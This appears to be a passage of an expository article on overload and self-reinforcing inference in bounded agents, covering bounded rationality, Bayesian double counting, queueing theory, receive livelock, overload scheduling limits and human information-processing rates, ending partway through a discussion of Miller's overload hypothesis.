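# Information overload and self-reinforcing inference in bounded agents

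## Bounded agents and the two failures

A bounded agent has too little time, memory or computation to find the ideal solution to its task. It may be a person, a government office, a mail-sorting machine or a computer program that writes text. Most bounded agents do useful work most of the time, but they are prone to two failures. Overload occurs when the demands on an agent exceed its capacity, which is the most it can process in a given time, or hold at once, while its output stays useful. Self-reinforcing inference occurs when an agent reuses a conclusion as a premise or as evidence in a way that strengthens that same conclusion. Both subjects are older than modern artificial intelligence. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a new case because they can take in only a limited amount of text at a time and they take in their own output as they write.

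### Bounded rationality and bounded optimality

The idea of a bounded agent began as a criticism of economic theory. Traditional theory assumed an "economic man" who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option serves them best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed treating limits on computation as economists treat any other constraint, since the amount an animal can work out restricts what it can do, just as its top speed does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957. Simon's dictionary entry *Rationality, bounded* (2008) names two kinds of limits, on knowledge and on computational capacity.

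Simon's agent looks for a satisfactory option instead of the best one, a strategy now known as satisficing. For example, a homeowner may decide that $15,000 is an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. This can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. By searching only for clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of the two cases he tried.

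Satisficing is a plausible account of how limited agents behave, but it does not settle how well they could behave. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, proposes a standard for this called bounded optimality, which picks out the best program for a given machine rather than the best action. V(l, M, E) is the average utility that a program l earns when a machine M runs it in a range of environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest V(l, M, E) of all the programs that M can run.

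A bounded agent may be unable to find the best action in time. A chess program that searches every line to the end will find the right move, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian call a behaviour feasible for a machine if some program running on that machine can produce it at the right times, and many computable behaviours are not feasible. Looking for the best action after accounting for the time spent thinking doesn't help, because the agent must then also work out how long to think, which is often harder than the original problem.

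In one of their examples, an agent has three procedures for choosing an action. One takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. The slowest procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so on its own it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The agent therefore does better with the 5-second procedure, even though the slowest gives better answers. If the agent knew that the deadline would fall at exactly 10 seconds, it should run the slowest.

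A bounded-optimal agent therefore makes mistakes, and some mistakes are unavoidable. A failure counts as avoidable only if another program on the same machine would have done better. This standard is hard to apply. Russell and Subramanian proved their results for a simple class of machines and could not name the best chess program for a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory.

### Rate, amount and depth

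The phrase "too small for the task" covers three separate limits, and easing one may do nothing for another.

An agent's rate of processing is how much it can deal with in a given time. Russell and Subramanian illustrate it with an automated mail sorter that reads the address on each piece of mail and sends it to a bin. The machine jams if the next piece arrives before it has binned or rejected the current one. Simon gives a human example in a talk published as part of a book chapter in 1971 and excerpted in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018). A foreign office's teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world, so it replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently no one asked whether the people who had to read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could keep up.

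The amount held at once is how many items an agent can bring together in a single step. For people the usual estimates are a handful. The economists Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026), in *Getting the Picture*, build a theory of reasoning on this limit and compare their agent to a computer with a vast hard drive and very little working memory. Their example is a Mr Green, who must decide whether to take a $400,000 capital gain this year, when his other income is $100,000, or next year, when it will be $200,000. In each year he owes the larger of two taxes:

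- the ordinary tax, at 30% of income and 15% of the gain;
- a minimum tax, at 25% of income and gain together, above an exemption of $100,000.

He knows all of this, and it follows with certainty that he will pay $155,000 in total tax if he waits and $160,000 if he sells now. Hardly anyone can see that just by reading the list. A person in a hurry may notice that the gain is taxed at 15% in either year, conclude that timing makes no difference, and lose $5,000 by selling now.

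Depth of inference is how many steps an agent can take from what it knows towards what follows from it. Standard theories of rational belief set no limit on this depth, because they assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty in the 1960s with a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires the person to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The definition of π fixes every digit, so the person needs no outside fact, but the chain of steps is too long to be worth following. Limited depth also appears in games. In a model called level-k thinking, a level-0 player follows a naive rule, a player at each higher level makes the best reply to a player one level below, and each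 person stops at some finite level.

An agent can often trade one of these resources for another. To find his minimum tax for a sale this year, Mr Green can add $100,000 and $400,000, subtract the exemption, and take 25% of the remaining $400,000 to get $100,000. He never handles more than two quantities at a time, but working this way takes more steps and more time, which an agent with new problems arriving every minute may not have.

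*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, describes two chess programs that show the limits of such trades. One looks up its reply in a table that lists positions and the move that has worked best from each. The other uses a chess engine to explore possible continuations. More memory improves only the first program, and more computing time per move improves only the second. Hyland and colleagues add that an agent is bounded relative to a set of goals. For example, a calculator is nearly perfect at the arithmetic it supports but useless for proving theorems.

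### Overload, ignorance and distaste

A clerk can answer ten letters an hour, but twelve arrive. After an eight-hour day, sixteen letters are unanswered. No single letter is difficult, and the clerk's judgement is sound. The clerk is overloaded because letters arrive faster than the clerk can answer them, and could keep up if only nine arrived each hour.

Overload and ignorance are easy to confuse because both leave an agent without an answer, but they need different remedies. An ignorant agent lacks a fact, and supplying it solves the problem. Mr Green already has the facts he needs, and an adviser who sent him forty more pages on the tax code would probably make his position worse. The economist Martin Shubik made a related point in the same chapter as Simon's talk. In a passage that Caulfield reproduces, he observed that full financial accounts do not protect the average shareholder, and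 that a swindler can use details and footnotes the shareholder does not understand.

Dislike of variety can also look like overload. A shopper who faces sixty kinds of jam and leaves with none may be unable to compare them, or may simply dislike having so many options. Economists use the term choice overload when people choose less readily, or less well, as options multiply. Akerlof and colleagues explain this pattern by limited capacity. As a choice grows more complex, an agent who can combine only a few facts finds it harder to conclude which option is best, and so delays or accepts the default. Their model shows that limited capacity is enough to produce the pattern without any dislike of variety, but not that it is the cause in a particular shop. One test would be to give the shopper more time, or a way to compare the jams two at a time. Either should help a shopper who is overloaded,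 and there is no obvious reason why it should help one who dislikes variety.

### An echo taken for evidence

Self-reinforcing inference can occur with very little information and no hurry. A joke in Warren Buffett's 1985 letter to shareholders, reprinted by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2014), is a pure example. An oil prospector arrives in heaven and learns that the compound for oil men is full. He shouts that someone has discovered oil in hell, and the whole compound empties. St Peter invites him to move in, but he declines because, with so many people leaving, there might be some truth in the rumour he started.

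The same thing can happen to careful people. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, describe a diner who posts a poor rating of a restaurant. A second diner reads it, is swayed by it, and posts a poor rating too. The first diner returns to the site, takes the second rating as confirmation, and posts another. Engineers call this "data incest", where an agent bases its belief on the actions of others without allowing for the possibility that it prompted those actions. The prospector could have remembered who started the rumour, but the diner has no way to see what influenced the second rating. Because the limit here is one of knowledge, a faster or more patient diner would make the same error.

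The size of the error depends on how evidence ought to change a belief. The standard rule is Bayesian updating, which is simplest to state in terms of odds. The odds for a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. An agent updates by multiplying its prior odds (the odds before the evidence) by a ratio that measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

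Suppose a prospector thinks a field is as likely to hold oil as not, so his prior odds are 1:1. A survey comes out positive for 60% of fields with oil and 20% of fields without. A positive result is therefore three times as likely if the field holds oil, so his new odds are 3:1, a probability of 75%.

Many writers prefer log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, odds of 1:1 become 0 and odds of 3:1 become about 1.10. The survey adds 1.10 to the prospector's log-odds. A second positive survey of the same quality adds another 1.10 if it is independent of the first. The total of 2.20 corresponds to odds of 9:1, or a probability of 90%.

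The evidence must be independent. The full rule for a second piece of evidence compares its probability, *given the first*, if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. When two surveys err for unrelated reasons, the first result doesn't change this comparison, so the second survey keeps its ratio of 3:1. Now suppose the second document is a photocopy of the first report. If the report is positive, the photocopy is certain to be positive whether or not there is oil. The ratio is therefore 1:1, its logarithm is 0, and the belief should stay at 75%. A prospector who adds 1.10 anyway reaches 90% by double counting, which means treating one piece of evidence as two or more independent pieces. The photocopy at least copies a real survey, whereas the crowd that left heaven repeated a claim with no evidence behind it and would have left whether or not hell had oil. Hamdi and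 Krishnamurthy trace the overconfidence in their network to the same false assumption that reports are independent.

### How a language model works

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so each output token becomes input for everything that follows. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. Inside the model, a calculation called attention assigns weights, for each position, to the tokens available there and blends their information in proportion to those weights. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, and it has to hold both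 the user's material and the model's own output. Many models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Hyland and colleagues list a limited context window and a fixed inference budget (the computation an agent may use on a task while it runs) among the hard constraints that can bound an agent. The window limits how much the model can hold at once, and the budget limits how far it can carry a line of reasoning. In a chain of thought, the model uses its budget to work in steps, much as Mr Green does, writing down intermediate results that later tokens can build on. Wrong intermediate results enter the context in the same way. Apart from any markers that the software adds, the model processes a sentence it has just generated by the same calculation as a sentence the user supplied, so its conclusions can become premises for further reasoning. Experiments are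 needed to determine whether those conclusions gain strength in the process.

### When an agent is disabled

An agent is disabled, rather than merely mistaken, when its useful output stops or falls below what it was before the demands rose or the loop began. Usefulness must be judged by a standard outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian, for example, use a utility function that depends on what happens in the world, not on how much work the program did.

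A clerk who receives twelve letters an hour and sends ten good replies is overloaded but not disabled. If the pile grows so large that the clerk spends half of every hour searching through it and answers only five letters, the overload has partly disabled the clerk. If no replies go out, the clerk is completely disabled. Mistakes count by reducing the number of useful replies, so ten replies an hour with one wrong count as nine. If the clerk has always worked at that standard, nothing has failed. A language model that writes ten thousand tokens of repetition and never reaches an answer is also disabled.

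By the same test, a prospector who is 90% confident of something when he should be 75% confident has made an error and may lose money by it, but he can still survey fields, read reports and change his mind. To show that self-reinforcing inference disables an agent, we must measure what the agent gets done, as well as show that it is overconfident.

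## When inputs arrive faster than they can be processed

In the example of the overloaded clerk, letters arrived at a steady rate. But most work arrives irregularly, which causes long delays even when an agent has enough capacity on average.

### Delay in a queue

The simplest standard model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, is the M/M/1 queue. It has a single server that takes items in order of arrival, and any number of items can wait. Items arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second. Service times are also random, and the server completes an average of μ items per second when busy. The two Ms stand for "memoryless", which means that the time already spent on an item doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to take, and the time since the last arrival doesn't affect how soon the next is likely to come. *Handling Overload Conditions* (Buttazzo, 2011), a textbook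 chapter on computers that work to deadlines, defines load as the arrival rate multiplied by the mean service time, which is λ/μ in this model.

When λ is below μ, the mean time an item spends in the system, W, is 1/(μ − λ). To see why, suppose an average of L items are in the system when a new one arrives. Each needs another 1/μ seconds of service on average, even the one already being served, because service is memoryless. The new item's service takes another 1/μ on average, so W = (L + 1)/μ. The average number of items in the system is also the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay, so L = λW. Putting this into W = (L + 1)/μ gives W = (λW + 1)/μ, so W = 1/(μ − λ).

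For a server that can complete 10 items a second:

| Arrivals per second | Load | Mean time in the system | Mean number present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 seconds | 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 second | 9 |
| 9.9 | 0.99 | 10 seconds | 99 |
| 11 | 1.1 | no steady value | grows by 1 a second |

Increasing arrivals from 9 to 9.9 items a second adds a tenth to the work but makes the delay ten times as long. The server cannot save its idle time for when several items arrive together. If items came at even intervals and each took exactly a tenth of a second, none would wait, even at 9.9 a second.

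If a server can process 10 items a second and 11 arrive each second, the backlog grows without limit. After an hour it holds about 3,600 items, and a new arrival waits six minutes. Short bursts also leave a backlog. If 20 items a second arrive for ten seconds, about 100 are left over. If arrivals then return to 9 a second, the backlog shrinks by only one item a second and takes another 100 seconds to clear.

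### Saturation and collapse

A server that can process 10 items a second still completes 10 a second when 11 arrive. It is saturated, meaning its output has levelled off at capacity. A real server can hold only a limited number of waiting items, so it must eventually discard one in eleven, but it can keep completing the other ten.

*Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel* (Mogul and Ramakrishnan, 1997) describes three ways a computer's output can respond as network packets, which are small blocks of data, arrive faster. In an ideal system, output always matches input. At best, a real system's output matches input up to a maximum and then stays roughly constant. In other systems, output collapses, falling as input rises beyond the maximum and sometimes reaching zero.

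Saturation can turn into collapse for three reasons:

- receiving an item uses capacity that the agent needs for finishing other items;
- results are worthless if they come late;
- the agent spends effort on items that it later drops.

### When receiving takes all the time

Suppose a computer takes 1 millisecond to receive each item and 4 milliseconds to process it, and always gives priority to receiving. Each finished item takes 5 milliseconds in total, so the computer can finish at most 200 a second. When 500 arrive each second, receiving them takes 500 milliseconds, which leaves enough time to process 125. When 1,000 arrive each second, receiving takes the whole second and the computer finishes nothing.

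| Arrivals per second | Time spent receiving (ms) | Time left for processing (ms) | Items finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 125 |
| 800 | 800 | 200 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

If receiving an item takes *r* seconds and processing it takes *p*, output peaks at 1/(*r* + *p*) items a second. At a higher arrival rate *a*, output falls to (1 − *ar*)/*p*, and it reaches zero when *a* = 1/*r*. The order of work matters as much as the time it takes. If the same computer finished each item before receiving the next, and could ignore the surplus without spending any time on it, it would keep finishing 200 items a second however many arrived.

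Many operating systems gave receiving network packets priority over processing them. When a packet reaches such a computer, the network hardware sends an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop its current task. The processor moves the packet into memory and queues it. Lower-priority software later takes packets from the queue and delivers them or sends them on. If packets arrive fast enough, that software never runs. The queue fills up, and the processor discards each new packet after doing the work of receiving it. Mogul and Ramakrishnan call this state, in which the computer is always busy but delivers nothing, receive livelock.

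The priority rule made sense in the early 1980s, when network hardware could store very little and a processor that was slow to collect one packet might lose the next. The rule also worked well for disks, which send interrupts only in response to the computer's requests, whereas a network connection delivers packets whether or not the computer has requested them.

Mogul and Ramakrishnan measured the effect on a computer used as a router, which passes packets from one network to another. They chose the slowest model in its family so that livelock would be easy to see. When the router also ran a firewall program that checked every packet, it performed poorly above 2,000 packets a second and forwarded nothing at about 6,000. Without the firewall program, output peaked at 4,700 packets a second. They expected livelock at some higher rate below 14,880 packets a second, the most the network could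 carry. By the formula above, the firewall figures would mean that the router took roughly 0.17 milliseconds to receive a packet and 0.33 to process it. These estimates are rough because the router received packets in batches at high rates, which reduces the time spent on each. Batching raises the rate at which livelock begins but does not prevent it.

Mogul and Ramakrishnan also found that a system's output depends on how much work it does on a packet before discarding it. One version of their modified router software removed the queue where the original had dropped packets, so packets reached the queue for the outgoing network before the router ran out of space and discarded them. Under heavy load, output fell almost to zero, lower than with the original software, because the router had used more processor time on each packet it discarded.

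Receive livelock ends once the input rate drops far enough, but a retry storm prolongs the overload because users or programs keep repeating their failed requests.

### When late results are worthless

Lateness can make useful output collapse even if receiving items uses no capacity. Suppose the server gets 11 items a second and completes 10, and a result is useless unless it is ready within ten seconds. After 100 seconds the backlog holds about 100 items, or ten seconds' work, and practically every item after that is late. The server still completes ten items a second, but its useful output is close to zero. If it had refused two of every eleven items, a simple form of load shedding, it would have accepted nine a second. By the formula, each would have spent about one second in the system on average, and nearly all would have been on time.

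Taking jobs in order of arrival is a poor rule when they have different deadlines. A common alternative is earliest-deadline-first, which always works on the job due soonest and interrupts it if a more urgent one arrives. On a single processor that can switch between jobs without losing time, this rule is optimal below capacity, meaning that it meets every deadline if any schedule can.

Earliest-deadline-first scheduling can fail badly under overload. Suppose a translator has three manuscripts that each need four days of work and are due at the end of days 6, 9 and 12. Working in that order, the translator finishes them on days 4, 8 and 12, all on time. Now suppose that, just before work begins, a rush job arrives that needs three days and is due at the end of day 3. The translator always works on the job with the earliest deadline and puts each job aside once its deadline has passed. The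 rush job is finished on time, but each manuscript then gets only three days of work before its deadline, so none is completed.

| Job | Work needed | Due | Days worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush job | 3 days | day 3 | 1–3 | finished |
| A | 4 days | day 6 | 4–6 | one day short |
| B | 4 days | day 9 | 7–9 | one day short |
| C | 4 days | day 12 | 10–12 | one day short |

The load has risen to fifteen days of work in a twelve-day period, and useful work has dropped from twelve days to three because the translator spends the other nine on manuscripts that nobody can use. Finishing each late manuscript before starting the next would not help, since A, B and C would be ready on days 7, 11 and 15. Declining the rush job would save all three manuscripts. Giving up A at the start would also work well, because the translator could finish the rush job on day 3, B on day 7 and C on day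 11.

Buttazzo, Spuri and Sensini (1995), in *Value vs. Deadline Scheduling in Overload Conditions*, call this pattern the domino effect, in which the first missed deadline may cause all the later ones to be missed too. It happens because the rule gives priority to the jobs closest to missing their deadlines, and under overload the agent often can no longer finish those jobs in time.

The domino effect can be avoided. In the same paper, Buttazzo and colleagues simulated sets of 100 jobs with random lengths, deadlines and values. Earliest-deadline-first did best at low loads, but its performance dropped sharply once the actual load reached one. Three other rules, which took each job's value into account, declined more gradually. Of these, the one that did best at high overload ran whichever job had the most value per unit of remaining work.

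### What a scheduler can guarantee without knowing the future

Even a good rule has to choose between jobs before it is clear what will arrive next. Buttazzo gives an example in which each job is worth as much as its length, and only if it finishes on time. Two jobs arrive together. One takes 10 hours and is due in 11, and the other takes 6 hours and is due in 7. There is time for only one of them, and the scheduler must commit itself within an hour. A third job, which takes 6 hours and is due 7 hours after it arrives, will come later:

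- If it comes by hour 4, the best plan is to do the 10-hour job alone, for a value of 10.
- If it comes between hours 5 and 8, the best plan is to do the two 6-hour jobs, for a value of 12.
- If it comes at hour 9 or later, the best plan is to do the 10-hour job and then the third job, for a value of 16.

No rule can make the right choice at the start in every case. An online scheduler has no information about a job until it arrives. Computer scientists compare it with an imaginary clairvoyant scheduler that has information about every future arrival. An online scheduler has a competitive factor of one half, for example, if it achieves at least half the value that the clairvoyant one does, whatever jobs arrive.

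Earliest-deadline-first has a competitive factor of zero under overload. Suppose it is running a long job with no time to spare when a tiny job with an earlier deadline arrives. It switches to the tiny job and misses the long job's deadline. Because the tiny job can be arbitrarily small, the rule cannot guarantee any positive fraction of the available value.

Baruah, Koren and colleagues (1991), in *On-line Scheduling in the Presence of Overload*, proved that no online scheduler can guarantee more than a quarter of what a clairvoyant one would earn. Their result rests on these assumptions:

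- There is one processor, and it can switch between jobs at no cost.
- The scheduler knows nothing about a job until it arrives, and then knows its length, deadline and value exactly.
- A job that finishes on time earns a value proportional to its length, and any other job earns nothing.
- Jobs can be extremely short, and some have no slack, meaning that they must start at once and run without a break to finish on time.
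- The overload can last for any finite time, and the load can be greater than two.

In the proof, an opponent watches the scheduler and decides what to send next. A short version of the argument gives a limit of one third. The opponent can send up to four large jobs, of 1, 2, 3 and 3 hours, each arriving an instant before the previous one is due. None has any slack, so the scheduler can finish only one. Alongside each large job, the opponent sends back-to-back tiny jobs that would fill the same period. If the scheduler switches to a tiny job, it loses the large one and the opponent stops sending tiny ones, so the scheduler gains almost nothing.

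Whenever a new large job arrives, the scheduler can switch to it or finish the one in hand. If it finishes the one in hand, the opponent sends nothing more. Whichever large job it finishes, the scheduler earns a third of what was possible. If it finishes the 2-hour job, it earns 2, while a clairvoyant scheduler would have done tiny jobs for the first three hours and then the next large job, earning 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Finishing the first job earns 1 when 3 was possible, and finishing either of the 3-hour jobs earns 3 when 9 was possible.

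Longer sequences lower the limit. With seven large jobs of suitable lengths it is two sevenths, and with enough jobs it comes as close to a quarter as we like, but never below it. To hold the scheduler to exactly a quarter, the opponent would need large jobs lasting 1, 3, 8, 20, 48 hours and so on, without end. Wherever the opponent stopped, a scheduler that had waited for the last job would earn more than a quarter of the total. Baruah and colleagues presented an algorithm that guaranteed a fifth. Buttazzo reports that Koren and Shasha later found one that guarantees a quarter, so the limit is exact.

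The limit is less severe when the overload is mild. Baruah and colleagues define the load as *b* if the jobs that both arrive and fall due within any given period need processing time of at most *b* times the length of that period. When *b* is between 1 and 2, the limit *p* satisfies 4(1 − (*b* − 1)*p*)³ = 27*p*². It drops from 1 to 0.385 as soon as the load exceeds 1, then falls to about 0.30 at a load of 1.5 and 0.25 at 2.

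The limit is lower when some jobs are worth more per hour than others. If the most valuable jobs are worth *k* times as much per hour as the least valuable, the limit is 1/(1 + √*k*)², which is one ninth when *k* is 4. If *k* has no upper bound, an online scheduler can guarantee nothing. The same is true if the aim is to finish as many jobs as possible regardless of length, as Baruah, Haritsa and Sharma show in *On-Line Scheduling to Maximize Task Completions*.

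A scheduler that does worse than a clairvoyant one has not necessarily failed avoidably in Russell and Subramanian's sense, because no program can know the future. But receive livelock was avoidable, since other software on the same router kept packets moving. Extra processor speed can make up for not knowing the future. *Performance guarantee for online deadline scheduling in the presence of overload* shows that earliest-deadline-first scheduling becomes optimal under overload if it can refuse some jobs and run on moderately faster processors.

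The quarter limits what an algorithm can guarantee and does not predict how much value an agent will lose under a typical load. Buttazzo considers it only of theoretical interest, because real jobs rarely fit the assumptions. Guarantees depend heavily on slack, the spare time a job has before its deadline. *ROBUST* (Baruah and Haritsa, 1993) gives an algorithm that spends at least half of any overloaded period on jobs that finish on time, provided that each job's deadline, counted from arrival, is at least twice its running time. If deadlines are at least *f* times the running times, the share is at least (*f* − 1)/*f*, or 80% when *f* is 5.

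On random jobs, a scheduler with the best possible worst-case guarantee may do worse than one with a weaker guarantee or none. In Buttazzo's simulations, Koren and Shasha's algorithm achieved less total value under overload than two simpler rules, because it guarded against the worst sequence of jobs by rejecting some that it could have finished and that would have added value.

A guarantee matters when jobs arrive in an awkward pattern. Baruah and colleagues compared their algorithm with a widely used rule, devised by Douglass Locke, that has no guarantee. With random arrivals, the two performed about equally. Their algorithm earned 91.5% of the total value of all the jobs under mild load and 17.5% under extreme load, compared with 89.7% and 17.6% for Locke's rule. The 17.5% does not contradict the guarantee of a fifth, because even a clairvoyant scheduler could not have finished all the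 jobs. They then sent the jobs in bursts, each with ten short jobs of 5 time units and one long job of 100 that had to start at once. Their algorithm earned 68.7% of the total value, while Locke's rule earned 3.3%, the equivalent of one short job from each burst.

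## Overload in people

Around 1960 the American psychiatrist James G. Miller proposed that living things respond to overload much as a livelocked router does. Taylor (1971), in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*, describes three stages in which output rises in step with input, levels off at capacity, and then falls towards zero. The last two stages are the saturation and collapse defined in the last section. Miller applied the hypothesis to everything from single cells to whole societies. Miller (1960), in *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology*, describes a review of more than a thousand articles. He concluded that researchers kept discovering the same curve at different levels under different names, and he suggested that overload could explain some mental illness.

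The router collapsed because its software did things in the wrong order. Miller's explanation for people was confusion, which sets in as they try to keep up with a pace they cannot manage. He also thought that they have ways to soften the fall, which he called adjustment processes. He listed seven, and the overloaded clerk could use any of them:

- omission: leaving some letters unanswered;
- error: answering some letters wrongly;
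- queuing: letting letters pile up until there is time for them;
- filtering: answering only certain kinds of letter;
- approximation: sending a standard reply that roughly fits;
- multiple channels: sharing the letters with a colleague;
- escape: going home.

Only help from a colleague adds capacity. Queuing is enough for a busy morning but not for a lasting overload. Omission and filtering both reduce the load, but filtering lets the clerk choose which letters to drop. According to Taylor, Miller believed that without such processes output would drop to zero as soon as input exceeded capacity.

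### Measuring capacity in bits

Miller stated his hypothesis in bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A signal drawn from *n* equally likely alternatives carries log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so lighting one of two lamps conveys 1 bit and lighting one of eight conveys 3.

Psychologists had been using this unit since the early 1950s to describe choice-reaction experiments, in which a person makes a different response to each of several signals as fast as possible. In 1952 W. E. Hick gave his subject ten lamps and ten matching keys. He varied the number of lamps in use, *n*, and found that the reaction time fitted *b* log(*n* + 1), where *b* is a constant. With logarithms to base 2, the reaction takes *b* for one lamp, 2*b* for three and 3*b* for seven. Other experimenters varied how often each signal appeared and found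 that reaction time still rose linearly with the information in the signal. If every extra bit takes the same extra time, it seems natural to describe a person as having a fixed capacity in bits per second.

Taylor puts the capacity at about 6 bits a second in one group of these studies, including Hick's. At that rate, choosing among eight equally likely signals takes half a second. Two other studies found rates between 12 and 24 bits a second. Some of the difference comes from the task. People sort playing cards more slowly when the categories are hard to tell apart, even if the number of bits is the same. They also respond faster when each signal has an obvious response, such as a key directly below its lamp. In one of the two studies that found higher rates, people played random notes on a piano. Their rate rose considerably as the range grew to about twenty keys, but with 65 keys they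 made mistakes even at slow speeds.

More recently, Zheng and Meister (2024) considered a much wider range of activities in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and concluded that people work at about 10 bits a second whatever they are doing. One of their examples is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. The typist depends on this predictability and slows down sharply when the letters are random.

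To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister turn to people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> arrangements, or 2<sup>65</sup>, so taking in its state means taking in 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Their other estimates include these:

| Activity | Bits per second |
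|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choice-reaction experiments | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that each cone, a light-sensitive cell used for colour vision, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. That is over a hundred million times what the typist uses.

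### Objections to the 10-bit figure

Zheng and Meister answer several objections to their estimate, including that some people are supposed to have photographic memories. In the best-known scientific report, from 1970, a woman studied a pattern of 10,000 random dots with one eye for two minutes, and on another day mentally combined it with a second pattern shown to the other eye. Memorizing the first pattern in that time would require about 100 bits a second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because no one has published a supporting result, and they add that a tenfold exception would barely change a hundred-million-fold gap.

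Another objection is that we see a whole scene in rich detail at a glance. The reply is that this is an illusion, since our vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze and we fill in the rest by moving our eyes. Anyone can check this by staring at one letter on a page and counting how many letters on each side they can read.

The objection that the brain absorbs a great deal without our awareness is harder to dismiss. Zheng and Meister discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains partly rewired themselves to match. The stripes limited the angles the kittens saw to about 40 degrees out of 180, and learning this takes only log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits. This answers one version of the objection, that the brain slowly learns the general statistics of what it sees. It doesn't measure what the brain does from moment to moment when a person keeps their balance on rough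 ground.

The figure also depends on what counts as a separate action. A typist strikes each key with a slightly different force, and Zheng and Meister treat this variation as noise because it makes no difference to the task. This is reasonable for typing, but they accept that a rate would be hard even to define for activities like dancing. Their estimates also range from about 5 to 50. The figure of 10 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for tasks with a clear right answer.

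Overload depends on what a task demands, so people are not permanently overloaded by the billion bits from their senses. The typist can ignore nearly everything in view. The brain seems to make this selection after the eye has registered the scene. In a 1960 experiment that Taylor describes, George Sperling showed people three rows of letters for a twentieth of a second. They could report only four or five letters. But when a tone just after the letters disappeared indicated which row to read, they reported that row almost perfectly. The unreported letters had therefore been available briefly, and were lost because people could not read them out in time.

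### Practice and the choice of unit

Choosing among more signals doesn't always take people longer, although it would if they had a fixed capacity in bits. In 1959 Mowbray and Rhoades had people push a button when a light came on, and compared two lights with four. At first people were slower with four, but the difference shrank with practice and eventually disappeared. In another experiment the same year, people rested their fingers on small metal plates and pressed whichever one vibrated. They reacted equally fast whether there were two plates or eight, apparently because the response was so obvious that it needed no practice.

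These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed capacity in bits per second. Suppose a practised person takes 0.3 seconds to respond however many possible signals there are. With two signals they handle 1 bit in 0.3 seconds, or 3.3 bits a second. With four they handle 6.7 bits a second, and with eight, 10. The calculated capacity keeps rising as the experimenter adds signals. According to Taylor, the psychologist Donald Laming concluded in 1968 that, by this reasoning, capacity might in some cases be infinite.

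Miller replied that we may not know how many alternatives a person is really choosing among. An experimenter may use only the digits 1 to 4, but people have a lifetime's experience with all ten digits. This could explain why adding digits makes so little difference. It also means that no one can calculate the rate in bits, since that depends on the number of alternatives.

Laming raised the more basic objection that people cannot be breaking down because they have exceeded their capacity in the sense defined by Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. Shannon defined a communication channel's capacity as the highest rate it can achieve with the best possible code, and finding that code may require very long messages and long delays. In a choice-reaction experiment, people have to deal with each signal before the next one arrives, so they have no chance to find a better code. People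 also differ from an ideal channel in how delay affects them. An ideal channel can gain from delay, but in one experiment people did worse when they had to hold back their responses by more than three signals.

The objection shows that Miller's wording is wrong, but it doesn't settle the practical question. We can measure capacity in the ordinary sense without an optimal code, by counting letters answered or notes played correctly, as long as we don't assume that the result for one task applies to another or stays the same with practice.

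### Testing the predicted fall

Miller's hypothesis goes beyond a limit on output, since it predicts that output will fall if input keeps rising. Some of the evidence that Taylor cites for the hypothesis at the level of cells comes from a 1953 experiment by Brock, Coombs and Eccles. They sent electrical pulses backwards along the fibre of a cat's motor neuron, a nerve cell that controls muscle, and recorded how often the cell body fired. Up to 28 pulses a second, it fired once for each pulse. At higher rates it skipped some. Dividing each input rate by the number of pulses per response gives the output:

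| Input pulses per second | Response | Output pulses per second |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | every pulse | 13 |
| 20 | every pulse | 20 |
| 28 | every pulse | 28 |
| 42 | every second pulse | 21 |
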